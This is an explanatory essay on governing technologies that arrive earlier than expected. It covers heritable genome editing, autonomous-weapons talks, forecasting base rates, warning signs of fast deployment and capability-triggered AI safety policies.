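Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became much more practical after 2012, when scientists showed that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

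That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. In their closing statement, the organisers called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Any such use would also need proper regulatory oversight. The organisers recommended revisiting the matter regularly as knowledge and opinions changed.

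These conditions concerned the technology's maturity and society's readiness for it. The statement set no date and did not name anyone to decide when researchers had met the conditions. In 2017, a US National Academies committee softened the position somewhat, concluding that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. His work met none of the summit's conditions.

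| Condition set in 2015 | What He did |
|---|---|
| Safety and effectiveness resolved | His own data suggested that the edits differed between cells, and they did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people |
| Benefits that justify the risks, compared with alternatives | The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing sperm |
| Broad societal consensus | He kept the project largely secret until it was over |
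| Proper regulatory oversight | Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it, and a court found that his team had forged an ethics approval |

The twins were born before the technology had reached the stage set at the summit, but this was one developer's experiment, so it wasn't an early arrival in the same sense as drones or chatbots. It showed that a scientist with ordinary laboratory equipment could ignore the conditions, but not that the technology was ready, since the safety doubts raised at the summit applied fully to the twins.

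In addition to the summit's statement, many countries already had laws prohibiting heritable editing. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending bills to stop regulators from considering applications for it. Congress has to renew this ban each year and has done so repeatedly. China also had a prohibition, but it was a ministry guideline with weak penalties.

China acted fastest after the announcement. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and disclosed that a third edited baby had been born. In 2021 an amendment to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

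Scientists disagreed about whether to replace the conditions with a fixed waiting period. In March 2019, a group from seven countries called in Nature for a moratorium on clinical use and suggested that five years might be appropriate, the same length as the balloon ban of 1899. Other scientists preferred detailed standards for a first trial, and an international commission published some in 2020. The commission wanted proof that researchers could make the intended change reliably without causing others, and it would have limited the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. The World Health Organization's advisers recommended a registry of studies and a way to report rogue ones.

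No moratorium with a common end date followed. At a third summit, held in London in 2023, the organisers still described heritable editing as unacceptable "at this time". In 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups were raising money to develop the technology.

For seven years after He's announcement, no other scientist reported such a birth. The conditions did not stop He, but they probably influenced most other scientists, along with national laws and He's prison sentence. Such a rule works better for a medical procedure than for a weapon, because a clinic needs patients and a licence, while an army at war can reward whoever breaks the rule first.

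### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them since 2014 under the CCW, the treaty that produced the laser protocol. Campaigners for a ban had the protocol's success in mind. Human Rights Watch told delegates in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet but were "years, not decades, away", and that states should therefore ban them in advance.

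In November 2017 the talks moved to a formal group of governmental experts. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) summarises the session of 15 November. It is not a full transcript, and Ray Acheson works for an organisation that supports a ban, but it sets out opponents' arguments in detail. France, Germany and Russia wanted any definition of fully autonomous weapons to cover only future systems. Switzerland thought most delegations agreed the weapons did not yet exist but might soon, and Russia said that nobody would deploy them "any time soon".

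Opponents of a treaty also had reasons that did not depend on the technology's maturity.

| State | Argument from immaturity | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Too early for a ban | Each country's own weapons reviews are the best safeguard, and autonomy can reduce harm to civilians |
| United Kingdom | Too early for a ban before states agree on a definition | National reviews, with responsibility resting on commanders and operators |
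| Israel | The weapons are futuristic, and it is too early even to define them | National reviews, and less danger to civilians and friendly troops |
| Russia | No deployment soon, and existing definitions are too theoretical | Machines already do some targeting better than people |
| France and Germany | A ban is premature | A political declaration and a code of conduct would be a better next step |

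Because decisions required consensus, the British and Israeli positions together blocked progress. Britain would not consider a ban without a definition, and Israel would not support work on a definition. Supporters of a ban replied that states had started negotiating about blinding lasers without first defining them. China, which said it favoured a ban, warned against building "the fence after the sheep are eaten".

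Whether autonomous weapons existed in 2017 depended heavily on the definition. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without a further human decision. It fits the simple definition because it selects and attacks its own target, but it doesn't fit Britain's description of a system that can understand a "high level of intent" and choose how to achieve it. A state that adopts a demanding enough definition can still truthfully say that autonomous weapons lie in the future, even if its army already uses weapons like the Harpy. For this reason, Egypt and Brazil objected to excluding existing systems.

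These statements show that delegates treated the matter as one for later, but they can't show that the weapons arrived early, because no state named a year. By March 2026 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was warning that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported growing concern about partly autonomous weapons that use AI, which armies had already used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

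### Is existing law enough?

By 2026 the United States and Russia were basing their case mainly on existing law. Their argument starts from the rule that the laws of war apply to every weapon, old or new. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. If an army can't use a weapon within these limits, the law already forbids it to use that weapon. Most states must also review new weapons for legality before adopting them. A machine isn't a legal person, so responsibility stays with the commander who sends it and the state that uses it.

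The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict what engineers will build. At the second Hague conference in 1907, for example, alongside the balloon declaration, delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" to the general rule against bombarding undefended towns. France, which opposed a special ban on air attack, proposed the change. The wording covered aeroplanes, rockets and drones without further amendment, and it bound Italy and Turkey in 1911, when the balloon declaration did not.

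But a rule can cover a new weapon and still be inadequate for it. The 1907 wording protected only undefended places. Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* notes that no treaty prohibited indiscriminate bombing of civilians in defended towns, and that aircraft made this gap far more serious. Lawyers drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923, but states never made them binding.

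Critics see similar gaps today. Countries review weapons differently, and one campaign group asked in 2017 how a reviewer could approve a system that keeps learning afterwards. Argentina doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough for a court to convict them when a weapon went wrong. States also draw opposite conclusions from the same laws of war. Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan said that autonomous weapons could never comply with them, while the United States and Israel expected the weapons to reduce civilian casualties.

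Negotiators faced the same disagreement over blinding lasers, which some, including Sweden, thought were already illegal. Sweden still wanted a treaty, arguing that a general principle "does not suffice" when states need a definite answer about a particular weapon. Existing law is therefore a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but it does not specify how much human control an attack requires, and governments disagree about that.

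### The review conference of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The CCW's review conference that November could have opened negotiations on one, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference works by consensus, and the legal news site Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept it from opening negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology.

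Immaturity seems never to have been the main obstacle for the United States. In 2017 it said that it was too early for a ban and that national reviews would suffice. Nine years later, when weapons much closer to autonomy were being used in several wars, it still opposed a binding treaty. Immaturity may have mattered more to France and Germany. They also called a ban premature in 2017, but by 2022 they were proposing to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate the rest.

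The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also faced American opposition, which ended within a few months. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies expect much more from them than they did from blinding lasers. For example, a drone that can finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot is less vulnerable to the jamming seen in Ukraine. Autonomy is also hard to separate from functions that armies already use, whereas the laser negotiators could exempt range-finders in one sentence.

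The conference instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. States will not decide whether the text should be legally binding until the experts have drafted it.

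## So how often does early arrival happen?

Nobody seems to have measured how often technologies arrive earlier than the people governing them expect. To do so, a researcher would have to list technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, then find the date by which forecasters or rulemakers expected each one and the date when people began to use it. No public dataset appears to pair these dates.

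The dates when technologies came into use are easier to find than the dates when they were expected. The Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) have expanded to study how fast technologies spread, could supply many of the dates of use. The expected dates would have to come from old forecasts, or from rules whose drafters rarely wrote down what they expected.

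### What researchers have measured instead

Several projects measure governance lag. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports finding no formal method for measuring it and tries a new one. For six AI milestones, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it records when the United States, Britain, the EU and China first officially recognised each one and when their first binding rules took effect. China was the fastest, with rules in effect 8.5 months after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2025, none of the four had a binding rule aimed at systems like AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes.

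The EU's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so its date is weak evidence that its drafters foresaw ChatGPT. The essay nonetheless treats the proposal as anticipating ChatGPT by 19 months.

An early version of the dataset in Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* covers 90 AI failures and weaknesses. It records the time from each one's first public report to the point when a regulator could act on it. The median was about 5.6 years, but only nine had reached that point, so the typical delay is probably longer. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes further indicators and calls for pilot projects to test them.

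None of these measures records when anybody had expected the technology, so they can't identify early arrivals.

### Sudden jumps in performance

The nearest substitute comes from AI Impacts, an American research project that wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looks for moments when a technology suddenly got far ahead of its own past trend. The trend serves as a kind of forecast, and the size of a jump is the number of years by which the technology beat it:

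jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine then raises it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth all at once, the formula gives a jump of zero.

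AI Impacts examined 38 trends, in areas from bridge spans to chess programs. It recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the trend, since noisy or patchy records can easily produce a jump by accident.

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
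| At least 10 years and clear | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| At least 100 years and clear | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Only ten events produced the 14 large, clear jumps, because one event can affect several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set records for carrying both passengers and military loads.

These percentages are too high for technology in general because the researchers looked specifically for jumps. They asked for suggestions on social media, searched for images of abrupt graphs and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggestions this way and had not finished investigating around 50 of them. It describes its cases as heavily skewed towards large jumps and offers the results only as a loose upper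 bound.

The rate also depends on the period. About 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point, but many of the records go back centuries. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. Regulators usually plan for a decade or so, so the 32% figure would badly mislead them. The 1% may be somewhat low for modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800, though records are also better for that period.

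### Why a jump is not an early arrival

Some of the largest jumps led to very little use. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before a new company used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

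The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed. It worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. The next working cable came eight years later. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record was about one mile, but the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

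A technology's performance can also jump without surprising anyone who has followed it closely. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, crossed long distances many times faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, and that a missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump.

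A technology can arrive early without a jump in capability. Ukraine's first FPV drones were adapted racing drones, and ChatGPT's underlying model was only modestly better than what developers could already use. In both cases, the main change was how many people used the technology.

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and errors in labelling images from 2010 to 2012. This is weak reassurance, because a ten-year threshold leaves out smaller surprises that would matter a great deal to a regulator. The virology result of April 2025, for example, came more than five years before the median forecast.

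### An estimate from six outcomes

Forecasts provide a direct way to estimate a base rate (the share of comparable past cases in which something happened). The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary of its 2022 tournament highlights six technology outcomes. Four are the AI results described earlier, which all came sooner than most forecasters expected. (A score above the forecast for a given date means that models passed the forecast score before that date.) The other two, cheap green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, were behind forecast.

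Four early outcomes out of six is 67%, but six cases are too few to take that figure at face value. A standard way to allow for this is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing any results. The next step is to ask how well each possible rate explains the results. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of four early and two late outcomes is proportional to

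p⁴ × (1 − p)²

A rate of 60% makes this result about 20 times as likely as a rate of 20% does. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted in this way, gives a simple formula for k early outcomes among n cases:

estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated rate of early arrival for the six outcomes is 5/8, or 62.5%, the same as the share of early cases after adding one imaginary early case and one imaginary late case. The weights also give a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, if the assumptions are right.

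| Outcomes | Early | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 of 6 | 62.5% | 29–90% |
| AI only | 4 of 4 | 83% | 48–99% |
| Climate technology only | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1–71% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. The four AI results share a cause, as noted earlier, and the price of clean electricity probably affected both climate technologies. If each field counts as a single case, one of the two outcomes was early. The estimate then falls to 50%, with a range of 9% to 91%, which is too wide to be very informative.

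The six outcomes are also a selected sample, since a summary of 38 questions naturally concentrates on the surprising answers. If six more technology questions, left out of the summary, turned out roughly as forecast, then four of 12 outcomes would be early and the estimate would fall by almost half, to 5/14, or 36%.

The four AI results are also test scores, so the estimate measures how often AI *capabilities* arrive early and provides little evidence about early deployment.

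### A less selective test

A survey of AI forecasts for 2025 avoids some of these problems because its organisers chose the questions in advance and reported every result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
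| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five test scores were clearly higher than forecast, two were almost exactly as forecast, and one was lower. The formula gives 3/7, or 43%, with a range from 12% to 78%. This is about half the 83% from the tournament's AI results.

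These forecasts looked only a year ahead, which explains part of the difference. The forecasters were also different people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so fast progress was less likely to surprise them. A technology can therefore arrive early for one group and on time for another, and the group that matters most for governance is the one that advised the rule-makers.

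Revenue is a closer measure of deployment than test scores are, and even these forecasters greatly underestimated it. Some of their error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion by Epoch AI's calculation. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion. The growth is evidence against the idea that AI's use always lags behind its test scores, though revenue can also grow because existing customers pay more, without many more people using AI.

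In the same survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, but a 30% event is not very surprising, and the company assigns the rating itself. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts, but that summer's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices.

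### Choosing the cases to compare

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Choosing a different one can change the estimate more than any improvement in the calculation.

The estimate for climate technology depends heavily on which cases are counted. The tournament's two cases, neither of them early, gave 25%. But forecasters of solar costs were too pessimistic for years, and *Clean technology cost projections* notes the same fault in projections for batteries. Adding solar power and batteries as early cases makes two early outcomes out of four and doubles the estimate to 50%. Adding more energy technologies would help less than it seems. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes a researcher's warning that the energy technologies in that study are correlated and that the study covers only one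 period.

Older evidence gives a rough ceiling for technologies in general. In the stricter counts described earlier, about 30–50% of the technologies on a list eventually arrived. If half of those came sooner than forecast, as the audit by Fye and colleagues suggests, then 15–25% of all the listed technologies came early. That includes technologies that came only a few months early, so the share that came early enough to matter to a regulator must be lower, perhaps as low as 5%.

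Software and communications have a higher ceiling because more of the predicted technologies arrive. About 80% of the computing forecasts Albright examined passed, and half of that gives a ceiling of 40%. Funk's list of commercial successes also supports a higher ceiling. All 12 technologies he found with sales above $10 billion depend heavily on computing, including smartphones, cloud computing and smart electricity grids. However, he did not try to make a complete list, and business journalists may write more about digital products. Computing's steady trends also make it easier to forecast, so the true rate of early arrival may be well below the ceiling.

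The evidence on military equipment in wartime is the weakest. Small drones are a strong example, and three of AI Impacts' ten largest events were weapons, though only two of those, the Paris Gun and the atomic bomb, appeared during a war. No one seems to have listed the weapons that armies hoped for at the start of a war and then counted how many arrived early, late or never.

Officials also don't know in advance whether they will be at war. Suppose a new weapon has a 50% chance of arriving early if a major war breaks out and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the chance of war is 20%. The overall chance of early arrival is then 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). Someone estimating in 2021 when small drones would matter should have used a weighted average like this, because using the wartime figure alone would have meant assuming that Russia would invade Ukraine.

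The same drone also belongs to several classes, since it is a consumer gadget, an aircraft and a weapon. Anyone who picks the class after seeing the outcome can justify almost any rate. It is safer to choose the class first, or to calculate the rate for several classes and see how much the rates differ.

| Reference class | Rough chance of early arrival | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies that experts discuss | 5–25% | Audits of old forecasts |
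| Software and communications | 10–40% | Albright's success rate for computing |
| Military equipment in a major war | 10–60% | A few striking cases and no list of failures |
| AI test scores since 2022 | 40–85% | The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey |

These ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals. The order of the top and bottom rows is fairly certain, since their ranges don't overlap. Software probably belongs above technologies in general, but the wartime range is too wide to rank against either.

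The table has no row for AI in practical use because the cases are few and mixed. Chatbots came early, as did AI companies' revenue, but robotaxis missed their promised dates for mass use, and models helped novices in the laboratory less than forecast.

Even the lowest range is serious for an agency that oversees many technologies. If an agency oversees ten unrelated technologies and each has a 5% chance of arriving early, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If each has a 25% chance, that rises to 94%.

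## Which warning signs separate the fast cases from the slow ones?

An agency can use a base rate to estimate how many surprises to expect, but not which technologies will cause them. To identify those technologies, it needs warning signs, which are facts observable before deployment that are more common among technologies about to spread quickly than among others.

### The National Research Council's signposts

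The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes several such warning signs. It defines a disruptive technology as one with sudden and unexpected effects. The Pentagon's research office and the Defense Intelligence Agency requested the study, partly because they expected enemies to use technologies from civilian markets.

The National Research Council advised forecasters to watch how fast a technology is improving and whether the improvement is speeding up. It also listed five signposts, meaning possible future events that forecasters can recognise and act on:

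- an existing technology stops improving in performance, cost or efficiency;
- new applications come to depend on one critical technology, which gives competitors a reason to invent a substitute;
- established producers concentrate on improving the qualities their customers have always valued;
- customers find the leading products overpriced and better than they need;
- the leading products require deep expertise or a lot of money.

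The last three come from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business scholar. In his theory of disruptive innovation, a newcomer sells something worse than the leading products but cheaper or more convenient. It first sells to people the leading companies neglect, then improves its product until it takes over the main market.

Two of the fast cases fit the warning sign that a task requires expertise or money. FPV drones took over work that had usually needed an expensive guided weapon, and ChatGPT opened language models to people who couldn't program. But heart surgery and nuclear power also fit this sign, and they have remained limited to experts for decades.

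The signposts also don't indicate how soon a technology will come into wide use. The council counted the internet as disruptive even though it took almost three decades to get there, so a technology can match the signposts and still leave regulators plenty of time.

### Why experts miss them

The National Research Council blamed most surprises on ignorance, which it divided into two kinds. In closed ignorance, forecasters can't or won't consider that they don't know something. In open ignorance, they accept that they have gaps in their knowledge but fail to fill them, often because everyone in the group has a similar background. Such a group may dismiss a technology after an early bad impression or a slow start, or may not imagine what people could do with it.

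Age can make this worse because forecast organisers tend to consult senior experts, although younger people often create new technologies and accept them more readily. Forecasters who rely only on historical data also tend to expect gradual change. The council thought surprise was most likely when a technology moves from one field into another, as racing drones later did.

These explanations are plausible, but the council did not measure how often each mistake happens. Its main remedy, consulting a wider range of people, also brings in more bad ideas. It suggested filtering these out by listening to sceptics, who would have been right about the Segway scooter and cold fusion. But sceptics were wrong to think Ukraine could not make a million drones in a year.

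### Have researchers tested such signs?

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) tested several parts of Christensen's theory. To avoid picking only famous successes, they studied every type of technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets, from lighting to painkillers. Of these 36 technologies, 55% eventually outperformed the leading technology, and some of those also helped a company overtake the market leader.

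They then estimated the hazard of disruption, which is roughly the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(hazard) = a(t) + b × cheaper + c × improvement + other factors

Here a(t) depends on how long the technology has been on the market. "Cheaper" is 1 if the technology cost less than the leading one at launch and 0 otherwise, and "improvement" is the percentage gain in performance over the previous year.

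A low launch price and rapid improvement both raised the hazard that a company would overtake the market leader. Starting out worse than the leading technology lowered that hazard, although Christensen's theory treats it as a danger sign. Only 12% of the technologies that started out worse were cheaper at launch.

To check the model, Sood and Tellis left out one technology at a time and predicted its outcome from the others. The average error in the year of disruption ranged from 0.6 to 6.1 years, depending on the type of disruption and the information they used. This is encouraging, but every technology in the sample had already reached the market, so the model can't help with a technology that may never get there.

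In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 of its own examples, taken from two of Christensen's books, and consulted at least one expert on each. In 60 of them (78%), the experts did not think established companies were offering more than customers needed. An agency that waited for customers to find products "too good" would therefore have missed most of these cases. Only seven (9%) had all four of the theory's main elements.

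King and Baatartogtokh also found failed predictions. In 2003, for example, Christensen and a co-author expected ultrasound to displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but ultrasound remains a specialised tool. Because King and Baatartogtokh sampled only supposed successes, their data can show how often a sign was missing but not how often it gives a false alarm.

Thurston, one of the theory's defenders, said in Xconomy's *How to Predict Whether a Startup Will Succeed or Fail* (2010) that he had spent four years refining a more technical version with large amounts of data. But his model predicts whether companies succeed, and a start-up can fail while its technology spreads.

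### Six signs precise enough to score

The six signs below draw on this research and on the cases in earlier sections. The second comes from Christensen, whom Digitopoly's *do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013) quotes as writing that disruptive products usually consisted of "off-the-shelf components". The third is based on the National Research Council's point that copying software costs almost nothing, while copying a fighter aircraft costs a great deal.

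1. **Steady improvement:** successive versions have become cheaper or better for at least five years.
2. **Ready-made supply:** people can get every essential part, or reach the product, through goods or networks that already serve another large market.
3. **Easy copying:** once one example works, producing another takes no factory and no rare skill.
4. **Urgent demand:** buyers or rival companies expect to lose a war, a market or a lot of money if they wait.
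5. **No permission:** people can start using it without an authority's approval, even if a court might punish them afterwards.
6. **Fringe use:** hobbyists, criminals, insurgents or other outsiders already use a cruder version for much the same purpose.

The scores use what people could have known just before each technology was deployed or, for the slow cases, when companies or forecasters made their predictions. The dates are summer 2022 for FPV drones, autumn 2022 for chatbots and green hydrogen, August 2025 for AI-assisted cyberattacks (the month before Anthropic detected the largely automated spying campaign), late 2016 for driverless cars and spring 2025 for novices' laboratory work with AI.

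| Sign | FPV drones (fast) | Chatbots (fast) | AI-assisted cyberattacks (fast) | Driverless cars (slow) | Green hydrogen (slow) | Novices in the laboratory (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready-made supply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Easy copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Urgent demand | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
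| No permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fringe use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signs present | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

"Fast" here means the technology spread quickly, which doesn't always mean it arrived early. The cyberattacks, for instance, closely matched a British forecast.

Several entries are open to dispute:

- **FPV drones, urgent demand.** By summer 2022 Ukraine was fighting a full-scale war and running short of shells. Someone scoring in 2021 would probably have written "no".
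- **Chatbots, easy copying.** Only a few companies could train such a model, but serving one more user took no new factory or specialist.
- **Chatbots, fringe use.** Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had been improvising stories with OpenAI's models since 2019.
- **Driverless cars, no permission.** California required a permit, but Arizona did not, and Uber moved its test cars there in December 2016.
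- **Driverless cars, fringe use.** Some Tesla owners were already taking their hands off the wheel, against the company's instructions. The entry is "no" because the car still needed a driver who could take over.
- **Green hydrogen, urgent demand.** After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union wanted green hydrogen to replace some of its Russian gas.
- **Novices, easy copying.** Anyone could open a chatbot, but each beginner still had to learn the physical techniques.

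### Which signs discriminate?

Steady improvement appears in all six cases, so it can't separate the fast ones from the slow ones. People rarely make forecasts about a technology that has stopped improving, so almost everything on a watchlist is improving steadily. This sign may still help an agency decide what to put on the list, and Albright's results for computing suggest that it helps predict dates.

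Urgent demand appears in two fast cases and two slow ones. Demand attracts investment, but investment did not quickly lead to driverless cars that made good decisions or to cheap green hydrogen. ChatGPT spread faster than almost any product in history, although there was little public demand for a chatbot before its release.

The lack of an approval requirement is also a poor warning sign, because only green hydrogen clearly needed approval. Removing a licensing rule can speed up deployment only if the technology is otherwise ready.

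Ready-made supply separates the cases somewhat better, appearing in three fast cases and one slow one. Easy copying and fringe use separate them best, since both appear in all the fast cases and none of the slow ones. Easy copying might matter because it removes the wait for factories and training, and fringe use might matter because it is evidence that a technology works without its developers' help.

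Both signs look weaker outside these six cases. Anyone can copy free software, yet most free software projects have very few users. People have paid to have their bodies frozen after death since 1967, and the practice is still rare. Fringe use is also a partly circular warning sign, because it can itself be the first stage of deployment.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People generally rated the ending they had heard as more likely than did people who had heard no ending, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know the ending.

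Technology forecasting is very prone to this bias. Gobble (2019) writes in *Identifying the Tipping Point* that tipping points are "easy to identify in retrospect" and extremely hard to identify in advance. Sood and Tellis quote a similar complaint from other researchers, that a technology's disruptiveness becomes visible "only in hindsight".

The scored table has the same problem, because both the signs and the scores were chosen after the outcomes were known. Changing two judgements would be enough to remove the pattern. Driverless cars would have four signs if the hands-off Tesla drivers counted as fringe users, and chatbots would also have four if the difficulty of training a model counted against easy copying.

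Six cases are also very few. A meaningless sign that is present in three of the six has a one-in-20 chance of matching the three fast cases exactly. If someone tries six independent signs like this, the chance that at least one matches is about 26%.

A fair test would require people to score many technologies now, including obscure ones, and then wait to see which are deployed quickly. The National Research Council recommended studying technologies that disappointed their creators as well as those that succeeded. Researchers also lack a shared starting point, since *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo and Hicks, 2015) found no consensus on what makes a technology "emergent".

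### The cost of false alarms

Even a good sign can be wrong most of the time if early arrival is uncommon. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 technologies and 10% of them will arrive early. A certain sign is present in 80% of the early ones and 30% of the others. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 early technologies, but it also flags 270 of the other 900. Of the 350 flagged technologies, only 80 arrive early:

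80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%

When the sign is present, the chance of early arrival rises from 10% to 23%, and when it is absent, the chance falls to about 3%. But an official who predicts early arrival every time the sign appears will be wrong more than three times out of four.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, even when the sign itself doesn't change:

| Share of all technologies that arrive early | Share of flagged ones that do | Share of unflagged ones that do |
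|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 47% | 9% |
| 55% | 77% | 26% |

The last row uses the share of technologies in Sood and Tellis's sample that caused disruption. A warning sign that seems very reliable for products already on sale can therefore perform badly for laboratory ideas.

A Spanish programme that looks out for new medical technologies offers a rough real-world comparison. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, 31% of the technologies it identified received a full official assessment three years after the programme spotted them. That is useful notice, but a technology can be assessed without being widely used, and the figure doesn't show how many important technologies the programme missed.

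Requiring two signs reduces false alarms. If the second sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it, 44% of the technologies with both will arrive early, but the agency will catch only 64% of the early ones, compared with 80% using one sign. In practice the gain would be smaller, because signs such as ready-made supply and easy copying often occur together.

Whether an agency should act on a warning sign that gives many false alarms depends on how much preparation costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose preparing for one technology costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm if the technology arrives early. Preparing for all 350 flagged technologies costs $350 million, including $270 million for false alarms, and prevents $800 million of harm from the 80 that arrive early. If preparation prevents only $3 million of harm per early arrival, the total benefit falls to $240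 million, which is less than the cost, and the agency would do better to ignore the sign.

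## How should rules triggered by capability be designed?

A regulator who can't tell which technologies will arrive early can write a rule that takes effect when a technology reaches a set level of capability. The regulator then doesn't have to forecast a date, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, measure whether the technology has reached it, and prepare a response in time. AI companies have published rules of this kind since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of the most serious thresholds in their own rules.

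### What the current rules measure

| Rule | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Any of four dangerous capabilities or uses | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Stronger safeguards and a published risk analysis |
| OpenAI's framework | A "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
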